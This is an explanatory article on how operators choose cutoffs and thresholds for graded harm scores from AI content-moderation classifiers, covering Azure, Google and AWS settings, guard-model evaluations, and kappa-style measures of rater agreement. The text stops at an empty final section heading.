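# Setting cutoffs on graded harm scores when the classifier is uncertain

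## What a graded harm scale is and what a cutoff does

Content moderation is the screening of text and images for material that a platform does not want to carry. Software now does much of it. Companies that offer chatbots and other products built on large language models often run a guard model alongside the main one. A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model itself, that screens users' prompts and the system's responses for harm. Many guard models output only "safe" or "unsafe". Others rate content on an ordered scale, for instance safe, low, medium and high, and whoever runs the product picks the level cutoff, which is the lowest severity level that the filter should block.

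Suppose one user calls another an idiot. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the company's commercial moderation service, lists a similar insult as an example of harmful content with a severity of 2, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 6 (high). The filter then compares that severity with the cutoff. By default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the service blocks medium and high content, and medium begins at 4, so the insult gets through. The operator of a children's game might lower the cutoff to 2, and the filter would then block the same message even though its rating hadn't changed. When the filter blocks a prompt, Microsoft returns an error to the program that sent it. When it blocks a model's response, the response usually comes back empty, or breaks off partway if the system was sending it in pieces.

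### Order without distance

Arithmetic on the levels can mislead because they are more like the hardness grades of minerals, which Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave as a classic example of an ordinal scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but it is not twice as bad, and the step from 2 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 6. Any renumbering that keeps the order leaves an ordinal scale intact, but this is not true of temperature in degrees Celsius, where equal differences matter too.

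Renumbering the levels of a harm scale in the same order doesn't change which messages a cutoff blocks, provided the cutoff is renumbered too. Suppose an operator relabels the levels 0, 2, 4 and 6 as 0, 5, 6 and 7. "Block 4 and above" becomes "block 6 and above", and the filter stops exactly the same messages. But renumbering can change how conversations rank by average score. On the old numbers, a conversation with one safe and one high message averages 3, and a conversation with two low messages averages 2. On the new numbers the averages are 3.5 and 5, so the ranking flips even though the messages are the same. Stevens wrote that means on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he conceded that psychologists often got useful results from them anyway.

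Software tools also do arithmetic on harm levels. One that Mozilla.ai documents in *Azure Content Safety* divides the Azure level by 7 to produce a score between 0 and 1, and can average the results. Level 4 becomes 0.57, which can be misread as a probability or as a little over half of the worst possible harm.

### The Azure scale and what trimming loses

Azure AI Content Safety covers four main categories of harm: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. A message can fall into several categories and gets a separate severity level in each. The full scale runs from 0 to 7, and Microsoft intends the level to indicate how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. The text classifier can return either the full scale or a trimmed one that merges adjacent levels in pairs, leaving four. The image classifier returns only the trimmed scale.

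| Full scale | Trimmed scale | Name | Default action for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | Safe | Allow |
| 2–3 | 2 | Low | Allow |
| 4–5 | 4 | Medium | Block |
| 6–7 | 6 | High | Block |

Operators can move the cutoff to low or high for each category, separately for prompts and responses, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off. The default varies by product, and for image models in its catalogue, Microsoft blocks content rated low or higher.

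Trimming the scale removes distinctions that an operator may need. In the hate category, level 2 covers statements that describe an identity group positively or defend it, while level 3 covers prejudiced and stereotyping ones. The trimmed scale scores both as 2. Blocking from low upward therefore stops both, and blocking from medium upward lets both through, whereas a cutoff of 3 on the full scale would separate them. Similarly, in the violence category, threats and violent fantasies (level 4) merge with direct instructions for harming particular people (level 5). The operator of a crime fiction site might well want to treat those differently.

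The hate example also raises doubt about whether the levels are ordered by harm. Microsoft puts a neutral mention of a group at level 0 or 1 and praise for the group higher, but it is hard to see why praise should count as more harmful. The lower levels may partly track how emotionally charged a statement is. An operator who picks the strictest setting relies on the boundary between levels 1 and 2, which in this category does not obviously separate less harmful content from more harmful content.

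Some products use the finer scale. WSO2, a software company whose products can pass traffic through the Azure service, sets its default cutoffs at 4 for hate and violence, 5 for sexual content and 3 for self-harm. These settings work as intended only with full-scale ratings. If the service returned trimmed ratings, self-harm content at level 3 would be rated 2 and pass, and sexual content at level 5 would be rated 4 and pass. The cutoff of 3 would behave like a 4 and the cutoff of 5 like a 6, and no error message would alert the operator.

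The names of the settings can be misleading. Microsoft's newer documentation labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, although "Low" blocks the most because it flags everything from low severity upward. *Configure content filters* describes "Low" as the strictest setting. Microsoft's separate tool for testing AI applications has a default threshold of 3, but a score of 3 passes and failure begins at 4. On Windows, each setting is named for the most severe content it lets through. Microsoft says there that "medium" returns content at levels 0 to 3, but contradicts this by also saying that it does not return content at level 3 or above. If the first statement is right, the default filter, the testing tool and the Windows "medium" setting all have a cutoff of level 4.

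### Two kinds of error

A filter takes one of two actions, and the content's true level is either below the cutoff or at or above it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented stream of 10,000 messages, 200 of which truly belong at medium or above.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| True level at or above the cutoff | 180, correct | 20, under-blocking (false negatives) |
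| True level below the cutoff | 490, over-blocking (false positives) | 9,310, correct |

Four rates describe such a table:

- Recall is the share of content at or above the cutoff that the filter blocks: 180 of 200, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of content below the cutoff that the filter blocks: 490 of 9,800, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of blocked content that deserved it: 180 of 670, or about 27%.
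- The base rate is the share of all content at or above the cutoff: 200 of 10,000, or 2%.

Nearly three of every four messages blocked here by a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate are ones the policy would allow, because the base rate of harmful messages is low. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). If half the messages were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 95%.

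All these rates depend on the level cutoff. Microsoft defines a false positive as non-harmful content that the system flags as harmful, which treats harm as a yes-or-no matter even though the scale is graded. The *Transparency Note* counts blocking the insult from the beginning as a correct decision, which it is with a cutoff of 2. Under Microsoft's own default of 4, blocking the same message with the same rating would be over-blocking.

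Moving the cutoff also changes the base rate (the share of items that count as harmful), which can distort comparisons. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 4,000 prompts and responses on five levels (benign, low, moderate, high and extreme). They scored guard models under three policies, "strict" (block from low upward), "moderate" (block from moderate upward) and "loose" (block only high and extreme). Half the items are benign and the other levels have equal shares, so the base rate is 50% under the strict policy, 37.5% under the moderate and 25% under the loose. On prompts, the guard model Qwen3Guard lost 19.2% on the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between the strict and the loose policy. Some of that loss may come from the lower base rate alone. If a filter had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% under both policies, its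 precision would still drop from 90% to 75%, and its F1 score from 0.90 to 0.82.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The table of outcomes depends on knowing the true level, but a test set contains only people's judgements, and people disagree. Ding and colleagues collected two annotations for each item and had a senior annotator settle the differences. The resulting adjudicated label is a single level that doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed. People can also disagree about what the words on the scale mean. Microsoft warns that a rating of "low" may not match what a human reviewer would call low.

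The classifier also makes errors. Microsoft checked the automated annotator behind its safety tests, which is a different system from the filter, by having it and human labellers rate the same material from 0 to 7. The material included 500 English texts for each type of harm. The company counted exact matches, matches within one level and matches within two. Agreement was high for sexual and self-harm content and lower for violence and hate, partly because the humans and the model worked from guidelines that had diverged. Two levels is a generous tolerance for anyone setting a cutoff. A human rating of 3 and a machine rating of 5 count as a match, but with a cutoff of 4, the machine's rating would block content that the human's would allow.

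Few products receive traffic in which half the messages are harmful, so precision measured on a test set like that of Ding and colleagues will usually overstate precision in live use. Other test sets contain no harmless content. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades responses from level 0 (safe) to level 4, but all 988 responses in its test set are at levels 1 to 4 (128, 302, 299 and 259 respectively). This test set can be used to find which levels of harm a guard model misses, but not how often the model would block safe responses.

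Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. The *Transparency Note* says that no estimate of accuracy holds for every use, and advises operators to measure error rates on their own data, perhaps starting with 50 items per category. If an operator drew those 50 at random from a stream in which 2% of items are harmful, they could expect about one harmful item, which is far too few to estimate recall.

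### The level cutoff and the probability threshold

Because the true level is uncertain, the operator has to set two numbers. The level cutoff c is the lowest level of harm the operator wants to block, and the probability threshold t is how likely a message must be to reach that level before it is blocked. If Y is the true level of a message x, the rule is to block x when P(Y ≥ c | x) ≥ t. The probability on the left-hand side is called the tail probability.

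Two invented messages show that one number cannot do the work of the other.

| | Safe | Low | Medium | High | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Message B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

With the cutoff at medium and a threshold of 0.6, the filter blocks B and allows A. With the cutoff at high and a threshold of 0.2, it blocks A and allows B. An operator worried about rare but terrible content might reasonably want the second policy. No threshold at a medium cutoff would reproduce it, because B's tail probability at medium is higher than A's, so any threshold that blocks A also blocks B. A filter that used only the most probable level would allow A at a medium cutoff, because A's most probable level is low, even though A is more likely than not to be medium or worse.

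Commercial services tend to expose one of the two numbers. Azure returns a level, so the operator chooses the level cutoff, while any probability threshold is hidden inside Microsoft's classifier. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* explains that OpenAI's moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence that content violates OpenAI's policy in a category. The operator can set a threshold on that score but has to accept OpenAI's definition of a violation, and the score comes with a warning not to read it as a probability. Google's filters return both a severity score and a probability score. The choice of threshold should depend on how serious the consequences of over-blocking and under-blocking are.

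Guard models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" also yield a number of this kind. Ding and colleagues converted the scores that a model assigns to the two answers, z(unsafe) and z(safe), into a probability, exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))). They chose a separate threshold on this probability for the strict, moderate and loose policies. But it is the probability of "unsafe" under whatever definition the model learned in training, not a tail probability for each level. Raising the threshold to imitate a looser policy lets through the flagged content that the model is least sure is unsafe, which need not be the mildest. Yin and colleagues found that the probability of "unsafe" is only weakly correlated with how severe a response is.

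## Why severity and probability of harm need separate scores

Severity is how bad content is if it is harmful, and probability of harm is how likely it is to be harmful. The insult from earlier, in which one user calls another an idiot, is almost certainly harmful, but only mildly, so it has a high probability of harm and low severity. The message "He won't be a problem after Friday" is probably about a colleague who is changing jobs, but there is a small chance that it is about a murder, so it has a low probability of harm and high severity.

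The two quantities fit into the blocking rule from the previous section. Since level 0 is safe, the probability of harm is P(Y ≥ 1 | x). For any level cutoff c of 1 or more, the tail probability is a product:

P(Y ≥ c | x) = P(Y ≥ 1 | x) × P(Y ≥ c | Y ≥ 1, x)

Severity enters through the second factor, which is the chance that content reaches the cutoff given that it is harmful. With invented numbers, the two messages might look like this:

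| | Safe | Low | Medium | High | Harmful at all | High, if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Remark about Friday | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The insult is more than six times as likely as the remark to be harmful at all, but the remark is 12 times as likely to be highly harmful. A filter that uses only the probability of harm can't block the remark without also blocking the insult. To block the remark, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.15, and the filter would then block everything else with at least a 15% chance of being even mildly harmful.

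A severity score alone doesn't show how likely the harm is. It might rate the remark "high", which is right if the remark is harmful, but 85 of every 100 such remarks are innocent. Even using both scores is a simplification, because a single severity score can't show that a message would be either trivial or terrible depending on what its author meant. Tail probabilities can, because they give the chance that the harm is at least as severe as each level.

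### Google's two scores

Google offers its Gemini models through two programming interfaces (APIs) that treat severity differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the API for individual developers rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and blocks content based only on that rating. Google warns that unlikely harm can still be severe. In its example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might consider "The robot slashed me up" more severe.

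Google's API for cloud customers, part of the product formerly called Vertex AI, returns both a probability score and a severity score. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines the probability score as the likelihood that a response is associated with a type of harm, and the severity score as how harmful the response might be. Both run from 0 to 1, and Google sorts each into the same four levels, from negligible to high. The customer chooses which method to use for blocking responses. The PROBABILITY method uses only the probability score, while the SEVERITY method uses both scores and blocks a response when either one reaches the chosen level.

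Google's documentation includes sample output for a response that the filter blocked as dangerous content:

| Category | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | High (0.95) | Medium (0.43) |
| Hate speech | Negligible (0.11) | Low (0.28) |
| Harassment | Negligible (0.11) | Negligible (0.19) |
| Sexually explicit | Negligible (0.23) | Negligible (0.09) |

The dangerous content rating is enough to block this response under either method at every setting. Even with "block only high", the SEVERITY method blocks it at medium severity because the probability is high. The methods differ on the hate speech rating, which has a probability score of 0.11. With "block low and above", only the SEVERITY method would block on that rating, so it would still block the response if the dangerous passage were removed and the hate speech rating stayed the same.

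Suppose Google's filter rated the insult as likely to be harmful but mild, and the remark about Friday as unlikely to be harmful but severe if it was.

| Setting | Insult, PROBABILITY | Remark, PROBABILITY | Insult, SEVERITY | Remark, SEVERITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and above | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Medium and above | Block | Allow | Block | Block |
| Only high | Block | Allow | Block | Block |

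The either-or rule blocks both messages at every setting. It can catch severe content that the PROBABILITY method misses, but it blocks that content even when harm is very unlikely, and it still blocks mild content that is probably harmful. Switching from PROBABILITY to SEVERITY at the same setting can therefore only add blocks. Neither method can block the remark and allow the insult, because a high probability score triggers a block at every active setting.

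Requiring both scores to reach the chosen level wouldn't help either, since at "medium and above" it would let both messages through. A better rule would lower the required probability as severity rises. For example, an operator could block high-severity content from low probability upward, block medium-severity content from medium probability upward, and always allow low-severity content. This rule allows the insult but blocks the remark, and it still blocks Google's sample response. How steeply the required probability should fall depends on how much harm each of the two errors does.

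Operators can build such a rule themselves, but only with the setting BLOCK_NONE, which turns off automatic blocking and still returns the scores. Google restricts access to this setting, and the more widely available OFF setting returns no scores. Operators should also be careful with rounded scores, because scores that round to the same number can have different severity levels. Google describes the probability and severity scores as rounded to one decimal place, although its samples show more digits. In two of these samples, a severity score of 0.285 for hate speech counts as low and one of 0.308 for harassment counts as medium, though both round to 0.3.

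### Defaults and names

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, both APIs leave these filters off unless the operator turns them on. Google cites the model's "inherent safety" as the reason. Some protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material, always stay on. The cloud guide's list of settings gives OFF as the default for newer models, but its instructions for sending requests directly still give "medium and above".

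Google's documentation is also inconsistent about the default method. The cloud guide gives SEVERITY, but Google's *SafetySetting*, a reference page last updated in October 2025, says the filter uses the probability score if the operator names no method. The reference page may describe older models, since a June 2026 version of the guide says that models older than Gemini 1.5 default to PROBABILITY. Operators can avoid relying on the default by naming the method in every request.

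The cloud console, the web page where customers can adjust the same filters, offers no choice of method and uses only probability. A developer who tests a prompt there at "block some" and then moves to the API with "medium and above" and the SEVERITY method may therefore see more blocked responses. The cloud filters screen only responses, according to Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, whereas the developer API can also block the user's input.

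Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the word "severity" in yet another sense. One set of checks in its Bedrock service returns a severity score in six steps from 0 to 1. AWS's *Score definitions* describes this score as a property of the content, not of the model's certainty. But the score measures how strongly content matches a category's definition, and a crude insult could match the "insults" category perfectly while doing little damage. The standard filters in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* instead sort content by confidence, from none to high, so a threshold that works for one score can't simply be reused for the other.

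### What guard models detect at each level

The pages where Google and Amazon define their scores contain no data on how the scores relate to each other. The best evidence comes from *BingoGuard*, whose test set contains 988 harmful responses, each with a human-checked severity level. Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. For privacy, level 1 covers responses that explain the dangers of data leaks, level 2 covers general information about hacking, level 3 covers detailed instructions for attacking someone's privacy, and level 4 covers actionable plans that could affect public order. The levels are based on seven considerations, including whether a response informs or incites, whether it targets one person or a group, and how graphic it is.

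One instruction in the rubric mixes probability into severity. If a response could mean several things, raters should choose the lowest plausible severity level. The rubric's example is a text about consuming "coke", which could mean cocaine or Coca-Cola. Raters following this instruction would label the remark about Friday harmless, so the training label would not reflect the small chance that it was a murder plan.

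Yin and colleagues built the test set by using language models to rewrite harmful answers into versions for each level, then having people keep the versions that fit the rubric. They measured how often guard models and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, labeled the responses unsafe. Most of the models date from 2024, so the rates below don't describe the best guard models of late 2026.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
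|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Detection rises steeply from level 1 to level 3 and then mostly stops rising. Llama Guard 2 missed nearly 8 points more of the worst responses than of those one level down, a gap about twice its standard error. The smaller drops for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could easily be due to chance. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard's training data, which mostly fall at levels 3 and 4 of their scale, explain its pattern.

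The low rates at level 1 are not necessarily errors. Much of this material is educational, and Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of BingoGuard's own safe/unsafe training because other test sets probably treat such content as safe. How well a guard model performs also depends on the cutoff. Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 59% if everything from level 1 up should be blocked, 66% if the cutoff is level 2, and 76% if it is level 3. But with a cutoff of level 3, the 46% of level 2 responses that it flags count as over-blocking.

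### Confidence as a measure of severity

Yin and colleagues found in two tests that a guard model's confidence tracks severity only weakly. In the first, they calculated the average probability that each of three models assigned to the word "unsafe" at each severity level. For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average did not rise steadily with severity. BingoGuard did better on this measure, but its averages, like Llama Guard 3's, were above 0.9 at every level.

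These averages are hard to reconcile with the detection rates unless they cover only responses that the model flagged. Llama Guard 3 passed about 90% of level 1 responses as safe. If it answers "safe" whenever that is the more probable of the two words, its average probability of "unsafe" across all level 1 responses could not have been above about 0.55. So the averages probably show only that, once Llama Guard 3 has flagged a response, its confidence is a poor guide to how severe the response is.

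In a second test, Yin and colleagues checked whether ranking different responses to the same question by probability gave the same order as ranking them by severity. Of the 279 questions in the test set with more than one response, the orders differed for 56 with Llama Guard 3 (20%), 70 with MD-Judge (25%) and 80 with BingoGuard (29%). Random guessing would put half of all pairs in the wrong order, so the probabilities carry some information about severity. Surprisingly, BingoGuard had the most mismatches even though its averages tracked severity best. When nearly all the probabilities are close to 1, tiny differences can decide the ranking.

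MD-Judge made some large mistakes. It gave a 0.26 probability of harm to a level 4 response that enthusiastically repeated a white supremacist slogan, but 0.65 to a level 1 response that warned against chemical attacks and explained the laws against them. Any threshold low enough to block the first response would also block the second.

Training on safe/unsafe labels makes such results likely. For each example labelled unsafe, the training penalty for a guard model is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to "unsafe". The penalty falls from 0.105 at p = 0.90 to 0.010 at p = 0.99. It doesn't depend on severity, so training pushes p toward 1 for a mild insult as well as for instructions for a massacre. Where labels vary among similar examples, the average penalty is lowest when p equals the share labelled unsafe. If 98 of 100 similar insults are labelled unsafe, the ideal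 p is 0.98, and if 15 of 100 remarks like the one about Friday are, it is 0.15. Even a perfectly trained model of this kind would therefore estimate only the probability of harm. Its output may still rise somewhat with severity, because the worst content is often also the most obviously harmful.

Yin and colleagues hypothesize a similar explanation, and BingoGuard's results fit it. BingoGuard also learned to rate severity, but as a separate task with its own prompt, and its probability of "unsafe" remained a poor guide to severity.

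Severity rating worked much better as a separate task. BingoGuard reached an average F1 score of 78.4 across the four levels, against 54.3 for GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt and 44.2 with none. The comparison favours BingoGuard, which had trained on thousands of examples written for the same rubric. A version trained only on severity scored 69.3, so also learning the safe/unsafe task seems to have helped. Learning severity barely improved detection, although the paper's abstract credits severity levels with significantly better detection. Removing them from training lowered detection on the test set only from 79.2% to 78.9%.

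A separate severity score can still depend on the safety verdict. Ding and colleagues object that earlier models with severity levels rate severity only after classifying content as unsafe. This applies to BingoGuard, whose severity prompt requires a harm category that the model supplies only with a verdict of "unsafe". In a product that followed this order, about 3% of level 4 responses and a quarter of level 2 responses would never get a severity rating. The operator could instead run the severity prompt on every response, but would then need either another way to find the category or up to 11 runs per response.

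### Graded guard models since BingoGuard

Many newer guard models still choose between two labels. *Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) proposes a new way to train guard models, but the resulting model still outputs only safe or unsafe. Other guard models have more levels, but the levels don't always measure severity.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls these "severity levels", but its definition of "controversial" covers content that may be harmful only in some contexts, or that applications may treat differently. To find such content, the Qwen team trained some classifiers to be strict and others to be loose by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. When the two kinds disagreed about an item, the team labelled it controversial. The middle level therefore contains borderline cases, however severe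 the possible harm. The insult would probably be unsafe on this scale, and the remark about Friday might be controversial or even safe.

The middle level lets operators adapt Qwen3Guard to different policies. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On prompts from the ToxicChat test set, the largest version had an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis test set, strict mode did better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English test sets, but that figure uses the better mode for each set. Either mode on its own averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard. An operator who can't tell in advance which mode suits their traffic should expect the single-mode average.

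Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, trained guard models with five levels and a continuous score for conversations about images. They describe the score as a finer representation of "risk severity". But for requests and responses, the levels come from the verdicts of three other guard models, including Qwen3Guard. If all three classify an item as unsafe, it goes in the top level, "unsafe core", and if they disagree, it goes in one of three intermediate levels. The researchers grouped the 12 possible combinations of verdicts by how often items with each combination were unsafe in existing datasets. This is a sensible way to estimate the probability of harm, but an insult that all three models classify as unsafe would be placed above a possible murder plan on which they disagree.

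Wang and colleagues also had people compare pairs of items and pick the riskier one, or call a tie. When the items were at least two levels apart, people picked the higher-level item 80% of the time and the lower-level item about 6% of the time. This supports the order of the levels, but "riskier" can mean either more likely to be harmful or more harmful. To find out which the levels measure, researchers could ask people about each separately, using pairs like the insult and the remark about Friday.

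## How agreement on ordered labels is measured

If two raters often give the same message different severity levels, a guard model that matches one will look wrong to the other. An operator choosing a cutoff from human labels therefore needs to know how well the raters agree. The percentage of items on which they pick the same level can be a misleading measure of agreement.

If two raters each block 6 of 100 messages at random, without reading any, they will still agree on about 89 of the 100, because 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887. Anyone who saw only "89% agreement" might think the labels were good.

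### Cohen's kappa and its weighted versions

Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed the most widely used correction for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree. The chance term, p_e, is the agreement expected if the raters worked independently and each used every level as often as they actually did. It equals the product of the two raters' shares for each level, summed over all levels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for anything worse. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, quotes Cohen's interpretation of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration".

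In this invented example, two raters label the same 100 messages:

| | B: safe | B: low | B: medium | B: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 56 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| A: low | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| A: medium | 0 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| A: high | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 100 |

They agree exactly on 56 + 8 + 3 + 7 = 74 messages. Chance agreement is 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.42, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.55.

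This calculation ignores the order of the levels. It would penalize the raters just as much for confusing safe with high as for confusing low with medium. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by giving partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ d_ij × o_ij) / (Σ d_ij × e_ij)

The sums run over every pair of levels i and j. Here, o_ij is the share of items that A puts at level i and B at level j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and d_ij is the penalty for that disagreement. With K levels, the linear penalty is |i − j| / (K − 1). The quadratic penalty, which *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives as the standard definition, is (i − j)² / (K − 1)².

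On four levels, the quadratic penalty is 1 for confusing safe with high and 1/9 for a miss by one level. All 26 disagreements in the example are one-level misses, so together they count as 2.9 full disagreements. Chance would produce 20.8, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 2.9/20.8 = 0.86. Linear kappa, which counts each one-level miss as a third of a full disagreement, is 0.73.

Both weightings assume that the steps between levels are equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Suppose the step from low to medium is five times as large as the other two, so the levels should be numbered 0, 1, 6 and 7. Quadratic kappa for the same ratings then falls to 0.67. The choice of weights also affects kappa in practice. *Do they agree?* (2015) examines an Italian research assessment that compared peer review with citation-based ratings, using four classes of merit. Kappa was 0.32 with linear weights and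 0.38 with weights the assessment agency chose.

### Alpha, AC2 and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement, but it allows any number of raters and missing ratings. The general formula, from Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average squared distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. In the ordinal version, the distance between levels c and k depends on how often the raters used them and the levels in between:

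distance(c, k) = n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k) / 2

where n_c is the number of times the raters used level c.

The more safe content a sample contains, the more ordinal alpha depends on the boundary between safe and low, which may not be the one an operator cares about. The two raters in the example used safe 120 times, low 40 times, medium 24 times and high 16 times, so the distance from safe to low is 80 and the distance from medium to high is only 20. After squaring, a disagreement between safe and low counts 16 times as much as one between medium and high.

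Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, objects that such weights depend on the sample and are hard to interpret. Gwet's own coefficient for ordered levels, AC2, uses fixed weights and a different chance term:

AC2 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = T / (K(K − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

Each pair of levels has a weight w = 1 − d, so identical levels get full credit. Here p_a is the weighted agreement, T is the sum of the weights over all K × K pairs of levels, and π_k is the share of ratings at level k. AC2 can use linear weights, quadratic weights, or a set that Gwet proposes for ordinal data. In Gwet's set, d is 1/6, 1/2 and 1 for misses by one, two and three levels on a four-level scale. The chance term is largest when raters use all levels equally often and shrinks as their ratings concentrate on one level. With two levels and no partial credit, the chance term becomes 2π(1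 − π), and the coefficient is called AC1.

The intraclass correlation treats the level numbers as measurements and asks how much of their variance comes from real differences between items:

ICC (one rater) = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

ICC (mean of k raters) = V_items / (V_items + (V_raters + V_error) / k)

V_raters is the variance due to differences in rater leniency, since some raters require more harm than others before they pick a higher level. V_error covers everything else. Averaging over several raters reduces both, so an ICC of 0.50 for one rater becomes 0.83 for the mean of five. If a product's labels each come from a single rater, the higher figure overstates their quality. Some software also offers a "consistency" version of the ICC that leaves out V_raters, so it doesn't penalize a rater who always chooses one level higher than everyone else, even though that rater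 would block far more content at any cutoff.

The same 100 messages yield quite different numbers:

| Measure | Value | Assumption about distances |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 74% | All different levels are equally far apart |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.55 | All different levels are equally far apart |
| Linear kappa | 0.73 | Steps are equal, and a two-level miss costs twice as much as a one-level miss |
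| Quadratic kappa | 0.86 | Steps are equal, and a two-level miss costs four times as much |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.87 | Distances depend on how often raters use each level |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.93 | Same as quadratic kappa |
| ICC, one rater | 0.86 | Steps are equal, and misses count by their square |
| ICC, mean of two raters | 0.93 | Steps are equal, and misses count by their square |

Quadratic kappa and the one-rater ICC are nearly identical for two raters, so reporting both adds little. In Krippendorff's own example, with four observers and 12 items, alpha varies similarly with how the five values are treated. It is 0.743 if they are unordered names, 0.815 if they are ordered and 0.849 if they are equally spaced numbers.

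### Agreement at a cutoff

A filter with a cutoff at medium turns the four levels into two. It makes no difference to this filter whether a message is safe or low, but it matters a great deal whether the message is low or medium. Quadratic kappa treats those two distinctions as equally important. Most of the disagreements in the example, 16 of 26, are between low and medium, and collapsing the scale at each possible cutoff brings this out:

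| Level cutoff | Both block | Only one blocks | Both allow | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of A's blocks that B confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 8 | 56 | 92% | 0.83 | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Medium | 12 | 16 | 72 | 84% | 0.50 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| High | 7 | 2 | 91 | 98% | 0.86 | 7 of 8 (88%) |

These raters can identify the worst content and the harmless content, but they often disagree about where medium begins. An operator who saw only the quadratic kappa of 0.86 would have no reason to suspect a problem at that boundary. The problem doesn't show in linear kappa either, because linear kappa is a weighted average of the kappas at the three cutoffs. The weight of each cutoff is the disagreement expected there by chance (0.48 at low, 0.32 at medium and 0.15 at high), so good agreement at low and high offsets poor agreement at medium.

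Raw agreement can hide even more when harmful content is rare. Here is another invented set of 100 messages, already collapsed at the operator's cutoff:

| | B blocks | B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A allows | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The raters agree on 92% of messages, the same rate as at the low cutoff in the first example. But chance alone would produce agreement of 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. B would block only two of the six messages that A would block. If A's labels were used to test a filter, most of the blocks counted as correct would be over-blocking by B's labels.

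Anyone who publishes graded labels should therefore report agreement at every cutoff, preferably as the four counts in a table like this one. From those counts, readers can calculate any two-level coefficient and the share of one rater's blocks that another confirms. With more than two raters, the publisher can average the counts over all pairs of raters. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) also averages over pairs to extend weighted kappa to several raters.

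Each figure also needs a confidence interval. Two confirmed blocks out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%. Whole-scale coefficients are imprecise in small samples too. For Krippendorff's 12 items, Gwet calculated a 95% interval for alpha of 0.42 to 1, or 0.31 to 1 after allowing for the choice of raters.

### Why rare harm lowers kappa

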